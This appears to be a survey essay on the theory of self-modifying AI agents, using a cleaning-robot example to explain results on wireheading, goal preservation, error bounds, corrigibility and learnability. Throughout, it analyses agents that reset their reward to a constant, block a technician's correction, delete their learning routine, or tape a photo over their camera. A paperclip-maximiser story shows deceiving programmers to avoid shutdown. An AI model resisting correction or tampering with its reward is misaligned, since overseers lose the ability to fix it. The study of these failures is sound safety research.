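The remaining agent uses the new utility function and expects its successor to follow the new policy. It also values overwriting at 10, because the new file returns 1 whatever the successor does. Predicting the successor's behavior is therefore not enough to protect the agent's original goal.

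The successor's score of 0.1 is an extra assumption. A file that always returns 1 makes every action equally good, so it gives the successor no reason either to clean the floors or to neglect them. If the successor kept cleaning just as well, the realistic agent would value the edit at 6 and be indifferent too, because it objects to the behaviour it expects from the successor, not to the altered file itself.

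### Why a hedonistic agent resets its goal

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either player has just won. Its initial utility function is the latest reward, and the designer expects it to look for good moves. But the agent discovers that a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to one that always returns 1. After that, it cares only that nobody changes the function back.

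Theorem 14 in their paper generalises the example. For a hedonistic agent, a policy that installs this constant function at every step is optimal, whatever world actions it takes, because no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ) and this one reaches that limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is the 10 in the table. Under this theorem, a chess agent that installs the function at every step is optimal even if it plays terrible or illegal moves from the first turn.

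The agent's behaviour afterwards is less certain. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, its only goal is to survive so that it can keep receiving perfect scores, and people may find it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

Miller and colleagues object to a similar account of wireheading, in which an agent directly manipulates the internal counter that is supposed to measure its progress towards a goal. They point out that this account conflicts with the principle that an agent judges a new goal by its old one. They conclude that observers were mistaken about the old goal: the agent had wanted a high number in the counter all along, and progress was only a means to it.

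Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly, for agents that subvert the evidence or reward they receive from the environment, and they don't count it as self-modification. But the same reinterpretation works for the chess agent. We can define a single function w that takes a history, finds the utility function the agent installed last, and returns the score that function gives. An agent that foresees its policy and always judges by w never changes its criterion, but it resets its stored utility function at the first opportunity. This is the same combination of new function and new policy, described differently.

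Under the original description, the chess agent breaks the rule that an agent evaluates the future with its present utility function. It follows the rule if w is its utility function, but w depends on the record of edits and so is not modification-independent. The agent behaves the same way under both descriptions, so whether it has abandoned or achieved its goal depends on which function the modeller calls its utility function.

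### Why an ignorant agent has no preference

Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except after one history, where they take the same world action but make different edits. An ignorant agent gives both policies the same value. The theorem assumes that the policies, like the belief and the utility function, do not depend on recorded edits.

The proof compares the two futures term by term. The same world action leads to the same probabilities for the next percept, and the utility function gives the same score to what follows. In the ignorant formula, the old policy also chooses every later action, and its choices don't depend on the record of edits, so the actions are the same in both futures and every term is equal.

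An ignorant chess agent would see no advantage in the command that resets its utility function, but it would have no reason to avoid it either. This indifference is probably safer than hedonism in any single step, but it offers little protection over time. If an agent breaks ties at random and has a 1 per cent chance of making some edit at each step, the probability that it makes none in 500 steps is below 1 per cent.

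The word "ignorant" describes the formula, not the agent's knowledge. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still maximise the ignorant value. Such a robot could correctly predict that the floors will be filthy after the edit and still rank its options with a formula that treats the old program as still cleaning them, so more accurate beliefs would not help.

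### What a realistic agent preserves

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the expected discounted total of its initial utility function, u₁, over what actually happens, including the effects of any edits. Hedonistic and ignorant agents can both perform arbitrarily badly by this measure while following policies that are optimal under their own value functions.

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. Let Q(h, a) be the realistic value, according to u₁, of taking action a after history h. If the belief and u₁ are modification-independent and the initial policy π₁ maximises the realistic value, then

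Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

for every history h that actually occurs, where πₜ is the policy the agent is running by then. However often the robot has rewritten its program, its next action is as good by the original scoring file as the one its original program would have chosen. The theorem concerns changes of policy, but for a realistic agent it also covers changes of utility function, since a new function matters to the agent only through the policy that results from it.

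The proof is by induction on time steps. The robot's first action is optimal because the theorem assumes that π₁ is. Suppose the action at some step is optimal but installs a program that would make a worse choice than π₁ after some possible percept. The robot could have taken the same world action and installed π₁ instead. By modification-independence, the next percept would have had the same probabilities, and π₁ would have done at least as well after every percept and better after one of them. Installing π₁ would therefore have had a higher value, which contradicts the action's optimality.

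This argument holds only if the belief gives every percept a nonzero probability. Suppose a replacement program behaves perfectly unless a fire alarm sounds at the next step, which has a probability of 0.001, and that after an alarm its work is worth 1 instead of 6. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045, so an exact maximiser rejects the program. If the robot were certain that no alarm could sound, the expected loss would be zero and it might accept the program.

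A realistic agent may still edit itself if the edit doesn't lower expected utility as measured by its initial utility function. It can switch to a faster program that makes the same choices, or to one that makes different but equally good choices. It may even replace its goal. The robot could swap "keep the floors clean" for a function that gives 1 whenever its action is the one π₁ would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. A successor with that goal would clean exactly as before. Omohundro concluded that systems will protect their utility functions, but Theorem 16 guarantees only that their behaviour will remain as good by the initial utility function.

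The theorem covers only histories that occur, which weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the robot vacuums at the first step and installs a program that would drive it down the stairs after any history that began with parking. The robot didn't park, so the program will never follow that instruction, and the edit does not lower its utility. Since every percept is possible, the theorem leaves out only histories that the agent's own choices have ruled out. This omission doesn't affect what the agent does in the model, but it could matter for a robot that sometimes makes a move its policy did not choose.

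The model also leaves out the motive for most of the self-modification Omohundro had in mind. He expects systems to be strongly motivated to improve themselves, because a more efficient algorithm gives better performance forever. The model's agent always finds the best action without spending any time on it, so it has no use for a more efficient algorithm. No matter how an agent rewrites itself, some fixed policy behaves the same way in the world. Edits affect neither percepts nor scores, so the fixed policy has the same value, and an agent whose policy is already optimal can lose value by editing itself but can't gain any. Theorem 16 therefore supports Omohundro's claim about goals in a setting where the motive to improve efficiency is missing.

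### Hibbard's earlier result

Bill Hibbard had already proved a related proposition in *Model-based Utility Functions*. In his model, a policy maps each history to a world action and the policy to use next, and the agent picks the pair with the highest value. He shows that the agent never changes its policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. A strictly better replacement policy would have to be strictly better after some later percept, but the agent by definition already makes the best choice there.

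The last condition breaks ties in favor of keeping the present policy. Hibbard asks why an agent would make the effort to modify itself for no improvement, and notes that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine likewise requires a proof that the new program is strictly better.

Hibbard's rule is a sensible one for an engineer to add, but it hides the difference between ignorant and realistic agents. The ignorant robot in the illustration valued both options at 6, so under this rule it would keep its file, as the realistic robot does, even though its formula still does not reflect what is wrong with the edit. Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard's proposition therefore holds for ignorant agents too. It shows only that some optimal policy never self-modifies. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way and shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. They consider this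 more relevant to safety because a designer wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its beliefs, even though his proposition implies that it will never choose to change its utility function. The agent can't judge a new predictive model by forecasting its results, because the forecast would come from the model it already has. It has to test the new model against its history, which the standard framework already includes as ordinary learning. His framework has no such test for utility functions. The robot can learn from its history that it predicted the wrong image, but no image counts as evidence that clean floors were the wrong goal.

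### When a realistic agent changes its goal

Miller and colleagues argue that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce better results as judged by its current utility function. The realistic agent follows the same rule. However, because Miller and colleagues drop the assumption of modification-independence, they expect many agents to change their goals.

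In one example, an AI would benefit if Alice treated it nicely, so it promises her a reward for doing so. Once she has treated it nicely, it has nothing to gain by giving her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she treats it badly and both are worse off. If the AI could visibly change its utility function so that breaking a promise greatly lowered its utility, Alice would believe the promise. The change is beneficial as judged by the old utility function, as long as other agents can at least partly observe it.

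The same thing can happen to the cleaning robot. Suppose the building manager inspects its scoring file and will provide better equipment only if the file also rewards quietness. With that equipment, a successor that cares about both cleanliness and quiet scores 0.8 a step by the old file, for a discounted total of 8. The edit is then worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, compared with 6 for keeping the file, so a realistic robot makes the edit. The numbers are again invented, but the example shows that an agent can judge by its present utility function, foresee its future policy correctly, and still end up with a different goal.

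Miller and colleagues think such changes could be extensive. Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser that gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to overrule them, it no longer wants to, and it searches its own code for hidden mechanisms that might restore its old goal. They suggest that among many closely matched competitors, AIs might give up almost all of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function. They count this against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, whatever the environment. An agent that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make these changes. A reputation for honesty could also bring some of the same benefits, although Miller and colleagues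 argue that people would trust it less in an agent that can rewrite its goals.

### Harmless if and only if realistic

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modifications and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. An edit is harmless in this sense if it doesn't reduce their measure of performance, the expected total of u₁.

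The paper calls it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by this measure. Expanding the realistic formula step by step gives the expected discounted total of u₁, with each action chosen by the policy that will really be in place. This is how performance is defined, so an agent that maximises the formula also maximises its performance. Theorem 16 adds that if the agent is optimal at the start, every program it later installs is also optimal, which does need a proof.

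The "if" half of the claim rests on conditions that its wording leaves out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result and gives examples of agents that violate them:

- The agent has a model of the world and uses its current utility function to evaluate future scenarios. Model-free reinforcement learners, which have no such model, violate this.
- The agent can predict how a modification will affect its future policy. Q-learning violates this.
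- The reward function doesn't itself endorse modifications. This may fail when the agent learns its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly which actions modify it and how, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) defines an agent along realistic lines, which reads its reward function from the state of the world and evaluates successors by its current function. A successor that acts on different goals gets a lower score, which discourages the agent from creating one, but the paper reports simulations in which the agent still fails to preserve its reward function.

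The claim is accurate as a comparison of three value functions with modification-independent utilities and arbitrary tie-breaking, but its "only if" half doesn't show that every safe agent must be realistic. Theorem 15 shows only that an ignorant agent may harm itself, and either Hibbard's rule for ties or a small penalty for edits would prevent this. If the ignorant robot lost 0.01 for any edit, overwriting the file would be worth 5.99 to it and keeping the file 6, so it would keep the file without foreseeing the effects of overwriting it. It would also refuse every useful edit whose benefit wasn't included in its formula.

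Harmlessness in this sense also doesn't mean that the agent does what people want. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports its rewards, and Theorem 16 would not apply. Everitt and colleagues also tacitly assume that u₁ captures what the designers intended. If the original scoring file contains a mistake, a realistic robot has the same reason to resist a correction as to refuse the line that always returns 1.

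## Agents that err, learn or must accept correction

Theorem 16 assumes that the realistic agent chooses without error, that its original utility function is the one its designers wanted, and that it knows what every edit will do. It also assumes that no edit can damage the agent's beliefs, so its ability to learn is safe. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for an actual cleaning robot, and dropping each one changes the guarantee in a different way.

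### Small errors of choice

Tětek and colleagues keep the policy-modification model but let the agent choose slightly worse actions than the best available. An agent is an ε-optimizer after a history h if its choice falls short of the best one by at most ε (epsilon):

Q(h, π(h)) ≥ the highest possible Q − ε

Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9, so it can earn at most 10, and ε is 0.1. Its first choice includes the choice of a successor, and all we know is that this choice as a whole is within 0.1 of the best. Theorem 7 then allows the expected loss from step t onwards to be as large as

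min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The proof starts from the first step, where the robot discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1)δ. This discounted loss can't exceed ε, so δ can't exceed ε/γ^(t−1). It also can't exceed 10, the maximum loss.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

The bound is tight up to a factor of γ. A chain of programs, each of which installs the next, can come close to it. The first 44 programs clean perfectly and the rest never clean at all. Discounted to the first step, the lost utility is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, which is within the robot's tolerance. Measured from step 45, the robot loses all the utility it could still have earned.

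Lighter discounting slows the decline. With γ = 0.99 and an error still at 1 per cent of the maximum, the bound reaches a total loss at step 460 instead of step 45.

An agent that can't modify itself avoids this decline only under a stronger assumption. The fixed policy "clean for 44 steps, then park" also loses just 0.097, measured from the start, without any self-modification. Tětek and colleagues' result for agents without self-modification therefore needs the choice to be nearly optimal after every history, although their combined theorem states the condition only for the empty history. The stronger assumption is reasonable for a robot that runs the same fairly good planner at every step, but less so for one that may have replaced its planner. The danger of self-modification is therefore that the agent can lose the process that kept its later choices nearly optimal.

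The bound applies to the average loss over percepts, and the loss in a single case can be much larger. A robot with a tolerance of 0.1 may accept the program that fails only after a fire alarm, although an exact maximiser rejects it. If the alarm sounds, the loss is far greater than 0.1.

Setting ε to zero recovers Theorem 16, but only "almost surely", meaning that the result may fail on percept sequences with a total probability of zero. Tětek and colleagues write that the original, stronger statement has easy counterexamples. But both papers use a finite set of percepts and require each to have a nonzero probability, so no finite sequence has probability zero, and the two versions differ only if one drops that requirement.

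Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. If the designers care less about later floors, they lose at most 0.1 by their own standard. If they added the discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, they care about step 45 as much as step 1, and the robot's tolerance doesn't protect them there. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a real agent will do better than this, but it doesn't predict that one will do this badly.

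### Errors in goals, beliefs and discounting

With the other three imperfections, the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong information. Tětek and colleagues call these agents misaligned, ignorant and impatient. Their "ignorant" agent has inaccurate beliefs about the environment and is unrelated to the ignorant value function.

Two of the three bounds use the same lemma. If an agent misjudges each policy's value by at most x, the policy it picks is worth at most 2x less than the best one, because the agent may overrate its pick by x and underrate the best policy by x.

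For a utility function that is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

Suppose the correct utility is 1 for cleaning under the desks and 0.96 for skipping them, while the robot's file gives 0.98 for both. The file is never wrong by more than 0.02. But the robot has no reason to prefer either action, so it may skip the desks forever and lose 0.04 per step, or 0.4 in total, which equals the bound.

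If the probabilities the agent assigns to any set of next percepts are wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.02 this loss is about 3 out of 10, far more than for an equally large error in the utility function. Small mistakes about each percept add up to large mistakes about the distant future. For example, suppose a single spill ruins the carpet for good. One route never causes a spill, and another causes one with probability 0.04 per step, but the robot believes the probability is 0.02 on both. If it takes the risky route every time, its expected total falls from 10 to about 7.

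An agent that discounts too heavily can lose even more. Let γ* be the correct discount factor and k = −1/log₂γ the number of steps in which the agent's own discounting halves the weight of utility. For γ close to 1, the largest loss is approximately

(2(γ*)^k − 1)/(1 − γ*)

The printed version of this approximation lacks the minus sign in k. Suppose the robot uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99. It can have floors that are clean for seven days and dirty forever after, or dirty for seven days and clean forever after. It chooses the first option, which it values at 5.2, over the second, which it values at 4.8. With the correct factor, the options are worth about 7 and 93. The exact bound for these two factors is about 87 out of a possible 100.

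| Imperfection | Example | Largest loss | Does the bound grow with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | 0.1 at first, 10 from step 45 | Yes, exponentially |
| Wrong utility function | ε = 0.02, γ = 0.9 | 0.4 out of 10 | No |
| Wrong beliefs | ε = 0.02, γ = 0.9 | About 3 out of 10 | No |
| Wrong discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | About 87 out of 100 | No |

The last three losses may be large, but self-modification doesn't make them worse. The agent still maximises perfectly by its own slightly wrong standard, so Theorem 16 applies and every successor acts equally well by that standard, preserving the error along with the goal. Even if the errors in utility or belief are random rather than chosen to do the most damage, the expected loss can still be within a constant factor of the bound (4 for utilities, 16 for absolute errors in belief).

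The expected loss of an agent with all four imperfections is at most the sum of the four bounds. The designer may be able to reduce this sum by changing the discount factor. A higher factor slows the exponential decline and makes the agent less impatient, but it gives errors of belief more time to accumulate. With γ = 0.99 and a belief error of 0.02, the belief term alone is about 133. The bound is then uninformative, because the agent cannot lose more than 100.

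### Ten assumptions and their alternatives

Tětek and colleagues list the assumptions behind their results so that other researchers can vary them.

| Assumption | Alternative |
|---|---|
| Every error stays below a fixed limit | Random errors, with large ones rare, or errors that are tiny on average but vary a lot |
| The agent can make any edit at any step, independently of what it does in the world | Limited access, although an embedded agent might turn this into almost unlimited access over time |
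| Beliefs and utilities are modification-independent | A utility function that discourages edits, if such a mechanism is strong and stable enough |
| Nobody can correct the agent | Operators who can correct its goals, knowledge or behaviour |
| Only the worst case matters | A full probabilistic analysis, which might show how large a safety margin designers need |
| Utility at each step is between 0 and 1 | A limit that rises over time, which works if discounting outpaces it but otherwise can give infinite totals |
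| Later utility counts for less | No discounting, or some other way of adding up the future |
| Each further step shrinks utility by the same factor | Other schedules, which either change with the date or make preferences inconsistent |
| The agent runs forever | A long but finite run, to which the results apply in part |
| Agent and environment are separate, and special actions change the agent | An embedded agent, for which self-modification may have no clear definition |

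They sort most of these into three groups. They consider the error model, unlimited access and modification-independence to be technical choices, and suspect that many realistic alternatives would still lead to exponential decline in the long run. They hope for better results from changing the problem itself, for example by adding human correction or a finite horizon. They consider the separation of agent and environment and the finite value of the future to be foundational, so changing them might require new theory. None of these expectations has a proof.

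In this model, an agent's awareness of its own unreliability does not necessarily make it more reluctant to edit itself, because it reasons about its errors with the same faulty planner. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that can reason more precisely about their own limits than about everything else.

### Why a realistic agent resists correction

The fourth row of the table matters more because a realistic agent with a mistaken utility function doesn't accept correction willingly. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of the design they recommend and refer to *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. Roughly speaking, an agent is corrigible if it lets its designers correct it.

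Suppose the robot's scoring file rewards bare floors, and the robot throws away documents that have fallen off desks. A technician plans to install a file that protects documents. The robot scores 0.6 per step by its present file, for a total of 6 with a discount factor of 0.9. The corrected successor would score 0.5 per step by the same file, for a total of 5, because it leaves some paper on the floor. Accepting the correction therefore gives the robot 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1. If blocking the cupboard door lowers its total by 0.05, blocking gives 5.95, so the robot blocks the door. It would give up as much as 0.9 to keep the technician out.

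The realistic formula provides no way to distinguish a correction from a corruption, because the only standard it contains is the one in dispute. This calculation does not depend on malice or a wish to survive.

The 2016 model has no technician, and Theorem 16 does not cover doors. Deriving the agent's resistance formally requires an environment that can replace the agent's policy, as in Orseau and Ring's models, and a world action that affects whether that replacement happens.

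### Why a value learner may stop learning

Designers who don't trust their first attempt at a utility function might build an agent that learns a better one. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can fail if learning works by replacing the initial function, because a realistic agent may then modify itself so that it no longer learns.

Suppose the robot starts with a file that rewards only cleanliness and will switch to one that also rewards quietness if the office workers complain about noise. It expects a complaint at the next step with probability 0.5. A quieter successor would score 0.4 per step by the present file, for a total of 4. Leaving the learning routine in place is therefore worth

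0.6 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.1

Deleting the routine is worth 6. The robot deletes it before anyone can complain, even if it correctly predicts that the workers would prefer the quieter version.

The result changes if one fixed utility function rewards cleanliness alone when nobody has complained, and cleanliness with quiet when somebody has. The robot then has a reason to listen, since ignoring a complaint would lower its score under the function it already has. It might behave exactly like an undisturbed learner of the first kind, but a complaint changes that learner's utility function, whereas here the function stays fixed and uses the complaint as evidence. Dewey's value-learning agent follows this second approach.

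An agent that always takes the action it currently considers best may never test a mistaken belief. Designers therefore make agents explore, for instance by choosing some actions at random. Exploration usually lowers expected utility as the agent calculates it, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring. If the robot wrongly believes that the east wing is always clean, this change would save it a few trips it expects to be wasted, but would also keep it from discovering its mistake.

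### An agent that ignores changes to its reward function

A designer can avoid the conflict over correction by making the agent deliberately ignore changes to its reward function, as Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna propose in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Such an agent neither seeks nor resists those changes.

The formula for the ignorant agent shows why this can work. The robot scores the future by its present file and plans as if its present policy will continue, so its calculation leaves out everything the new file would change. It values letting the technician in at 6 and blocking the door at 5.95, so it leaves the door alone. For the same reason, it has no incentive to add a line that always returns 1.

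In the 2016 paper this formula is a defect that usually comes from an oversight, but a designer who chooses it deliberately can make it more selective. A robot using the 2016 formula ignores every change to its policy, including a buggy program that makes it turn in circles. A designer could instead have the robot anticipate damage to its software but ignore changes to the file that defines its reward. The robot would then avoid the buggy program and still admit the technician, if it can tell the two kinds of change apart, which may be hard on a computer where both are edits to files.

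Ignoring changes has costs even when it works as intended:

- **The agent doesn't protect its ability to receive corrections.** If cutting a network cable shortens the robot's route and adds 0.01 to its score, it cuts the cable, even if technicians need it to send a new file.
- **It doesn't protect its reward function from anyone else.** An intruder with a harmful file gets the same treatment as the technician.
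- **It makes plans that its successor won't finish.** The robot may stack the chairs in a corridor in the morning and plan to return them in the afternoon, although it knows that the new file arriving at noon gives no reward for moving chairs.

The half-finished job could do worse than waste effort if the chairs block a fire exit. A realistic agent would foresee this job being left half-finished, but the same foresight would give it a reason to block the door. Some of this trade-off seems unavoidable as long as the agent judges everything by its present file. People would have to guard the file and the cable themselves.

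### When the agent doesn't know what an edit will do

Everitt and colleagues want to replace the 2016 model's assumption of known consequences with a general ability to learn what self-modifications do.

The later bounds relax the assumption indirectly. Suppose the robot installs a program that it expects to clean well, but misses a fault in it. This mistake counts as an imperfect choice, because the robot has misjudged how its successor will behave. It isn't one of Tětek and colleagues' "wrong beliefs", which concern percepts and don't depend on edits. Imperfect choice is the one imperfection whose effects can grow exponentially, so an agent that is slightly wrong about the world may be safer to leave alone than one that is slightly wrong about its own next version.

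Agents can also test an edit before adopting it, as the coding agents with archives and benchmarks do. It is then hard to decide how much a test on limited data can establish, especially if the edit changes how the agent learns.

### Edits that damage the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, later revised as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this difficulty with the theory of machine learning. They divide what an agent can change into five parts, which they call axes:

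| Axis | What changes | An edit by the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the agent learns from examples | Takes larger steps when it updates its dirt detector |
| Representational | The set of prediction rules it can choose from | Allows curved boundaries between "clean" and "dirty" |
| Architectural | How information flows through the system | Adds layers to its neural network |
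| Substrate | The computing model and memory it runs on | Moves to a chip with a small fixed memory |
| Metacognitive | How it selects and approves edits | Accepts edits after fewer tests |

The standard of success is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A set of prediction rules is PAC learnable if some finite number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best in the set, whatever process generates the examples.

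Whether this is possible depends on the set's capacity, measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "dirty if the sensor reading is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single reading clean or dirty but can't label a low reading dirty and a higher one clean. A set with a VC dimension of 1,000 contains a rule for every possible labelling of some group of 1,000 examples, so a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence that the rule will work on the next one.

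Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that a self-modifying agent keeps the PAC guarantee if and only if the rules it could reach through its edits have a bounded capacity. Their earlier version limits the capacity of each set of rules the agent might adopt, while the revised proofs limit the capacity of the union of all those sets. Limiting each set separately is not enough. Suppose each edit leaves the robot with exactly one rule, so that every set has a VC dimension of 0. If the robot can look at its data and pick any rule this way, the union has unlimited capacity, and the robot can memorise its examples as easily as if it had started with all the rules.

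The other axes mostly matter through this union. A new architecture changes which rules are available, and a new approval procedure changes which ones the agent can reach. A better learning algorithm can't restore the guarantee if capacity is unlimited. Moving between computers that can simulate one another doesn't affect the number of examples needed. But moving to a machine with a fixed number of memory states can make even the sensor-threshold rules unlearnable, because the machine can't store enough different values of k. Taken literally, this result covers every physical computer, but it is informative only when the memory is small compared with the task.

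An agent can cross the boundary through edits that each look like an improvement. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent makes an edit when it can prove that its utility will rise immediately. Suppose its utility increases with its fit to the available data and includes a small bonus for capacity. Suppose also that some edit can always add capacity without worsening the fit. Each such edit raises utility, so the agent keeps making them without limit. This proof of runaway growth relies on the capacity bonus, which the boundary theorem doesn't assume.

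This doesn't contradict Theorem 16. The realistic agent compares entire futures and already has beliefs about them, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent considers only the immediate change in a score and has to learn from examples. If their agent foresaw that an edit would ruin its later predictions, and its utility depended on those predictions, it would have a reason to refuse the edit.

### The two-gate rule

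To stay on the safe side of the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two tests:

1. The error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new set of rules lies within a reference set whose capacity is at most K(m), a limit that depends on the number m of training examples.

ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the reference set, and τ is the improvement the designer requires. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.07. Even if the old rule is 0.03 better than measured and the new one 0.03 worse, the true error still falls by 0.01. An agent whose true error starts at 0.30 can therefore accept at most 20 edits if no rule in the reference set has a true error below 0.10.

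The margin ε shrinks with the square root of the amount of validation data, so halving ε takes about four times as much data. The agent may use the same validation set for many edits, but only if the designer fixed the reference set and the thresholds before looking at the validation set.

The rule is better at preventing harm than at finding improvements. The earlier version claims that the final predictor will be nearly as good as the best one in the whole reference set. The revised proofs compare it only with the best one in the set of rules the agent ends up with. An agent that stops early with a poor set of rules therefore satisfies the guarantee.

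In the earlier version's numerical experiments, an agent that kept expanding its capacity reached a test loss of 0.409, 17 per cent higher than the 0.350 reached by an agent with a capacity limit. On the representational axis, the two-gate agent stopped accepting edits after a few early ones, while the unrestricted agent continued and became steadily worse at predicting new data. In another experiment, the set of rules stayed the same and the two-gate agent stopped training at a preset limit, which kept the gap between its training and test losses small.

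One objection is that modern neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than this theory recommends. Wang and colleagues reply that one large network may generalise well, but an agent that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk. The reported losses don't settle this, because separating the effect of repeated expansion from that of size would also require testing an agent that receives its final capacity all at once. The theorem shows only that learning is no longer guaranteed for every possible source of data, so a particular agent in a particular building may still learn well.

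The theory also assumes that examples come independently from a fixed source. The cleaning robot violates this assumption because its work changes the floors it later photographs. The main results treat one axis at a time, but Wang and colleagues expect real agents to change several at once, which could multiply their capacity. They consider it an open problem to find a usable measure for such combinations.

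### Correction that no longer works

A self-modifying agent might accept a correction without resisting and still change little, because its earlier edits have left it unable to learn from the correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) call this structural incorrigibility in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They want safe agents to be "teachable" as well as well behaved. After any permitted series of edits, a teachable agent can still take in new human information and apply it beyond the examples it was given.

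An agent could lose this ability in several ways. The robot might delete the features that distinguish documents from rubbish because they never affected its score. It might reduce the weight of human feedback in its updates, or adopt an approval rule that rejects any edit that would make the robot easier to correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that such changes can be instrumentally useful to an agent if feedback tends to lower its expected utility. The value learner that deletes its learning routine is a simple case. But in their argument the agent need not foresee a conflict, because ordinary optimisation could remove the same features by accident.

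Their experiment was small and used synthetic data. They compared a classifier trained up to a fixed limit with one trained well past it, and gave both the same limited correction after training.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

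The gap rose by about 93 per cent and the gain from correction fell by 11.8 per cent, while accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. But the differences in the last two rows are no larger than the spreads. One classifier trained for longer than the other, and neither modified itself. Wang and colleagues present the study as an illustration of the mechanism, not as evidence about deployed systems.

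One objection to keeping a system teachable is that firm limits on what it can do are safer. The paper agrees that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but replies that limiting present actions doesn't ensure that people can retrain the system when circumstances change. Another objection is that research on continual learning already covers the problem. The paper accepts that the formal descriptions can overlap, but says the problems differ in who controls the learning procedure, since a self-modifying agent may be able to alter or bypass it. The paper also concedes that keeping a system adaptable can reduce its performance, and recommends a limited reserve of adaptability instead of as much as possible.

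Such a reserve might consist of parameters that only corrections can change, so that ordinary training can't use them up. Before adopting an edit, the system would also have to pass a test showing that it can generalise from a small batch of corrections. The agent in the 2021 proposal lets the technician in but has no reason to remain correctable. The test would address this by rejecting edits that make the agent less correctable.

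The test helps only if the agent can't rewrite it. The revised two-gate theorem likewise requires that either nobody can edit the approval procedure or every edit to it preserves the capacity limit. The cleaning robot's gate therefore can't be stored on the computer in the cupboard unless something else protects it. Wang and colleagues suggest external approval, hardware restrictions or a monitor that the agent can't change, and note that each has limits. Suppose the designers put the gate on a second computer for which the robot has no login. A realistic robot still has a reason to find a way in if it expects the gate to approve a correction that would reduce its expected utility. A robot that ignores changes to its reward function has no such reason, but it also has no reason to protect the second computer from water.

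## What the utility function measures

A cleaning robot whose utility function rewards images of clean floors can earn a perfect score by taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera lens. The robot's program and utility function stay unchanged. Theorem 16 does not rule this out, because the robot's initial program may already have had a reason to cover the lens. Whether it had one depends on what the utility function takes as its input.

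### Four inputs for a utility function

| Input | What the robot's score depends on | Effect of the photograph on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | A number that arrives with each image | Rises to the maximum |
| Whole history | The record of all actions and images | Depends on whether the function takes account of the taping |
| Learned model | The robot's estimate of the state of the floors | None, if the model includes the photograph |
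| World state | The floors themselves | None |

Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which AIXI tries to make as high as possible by any available means. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, AIXI could further that person's goals, but could also threaten or deceive them, or get somebody else to take over the button. Heinisch would replace the reward with a utility function over whole histories. Designers would then have to specify in advance which patterns they value. This is harder than handing out rewards, but Heinisch considers it safer.

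*A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside it. Two buildings that produce the same history do get the same score, even if their floors differ. But a history also includes the robot's actions, so the function can give an image of a spotless floor a low score if the robot has just taped something over the lens.

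Designers usually care about the world itself. In Orseau and Ring's last model, utility can score the floors directly because the designers calculate it, not the running program. A robot choosing its own actions has no direct access to the floors. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) therefore treats utility over world states as an ideal that no agent can compute, and a model inferred from the agent's history as the best substitute.

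### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied the taped lens in a general form. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a "delusion box" between the inner environment and the agent's senses. Each step goes as follows:

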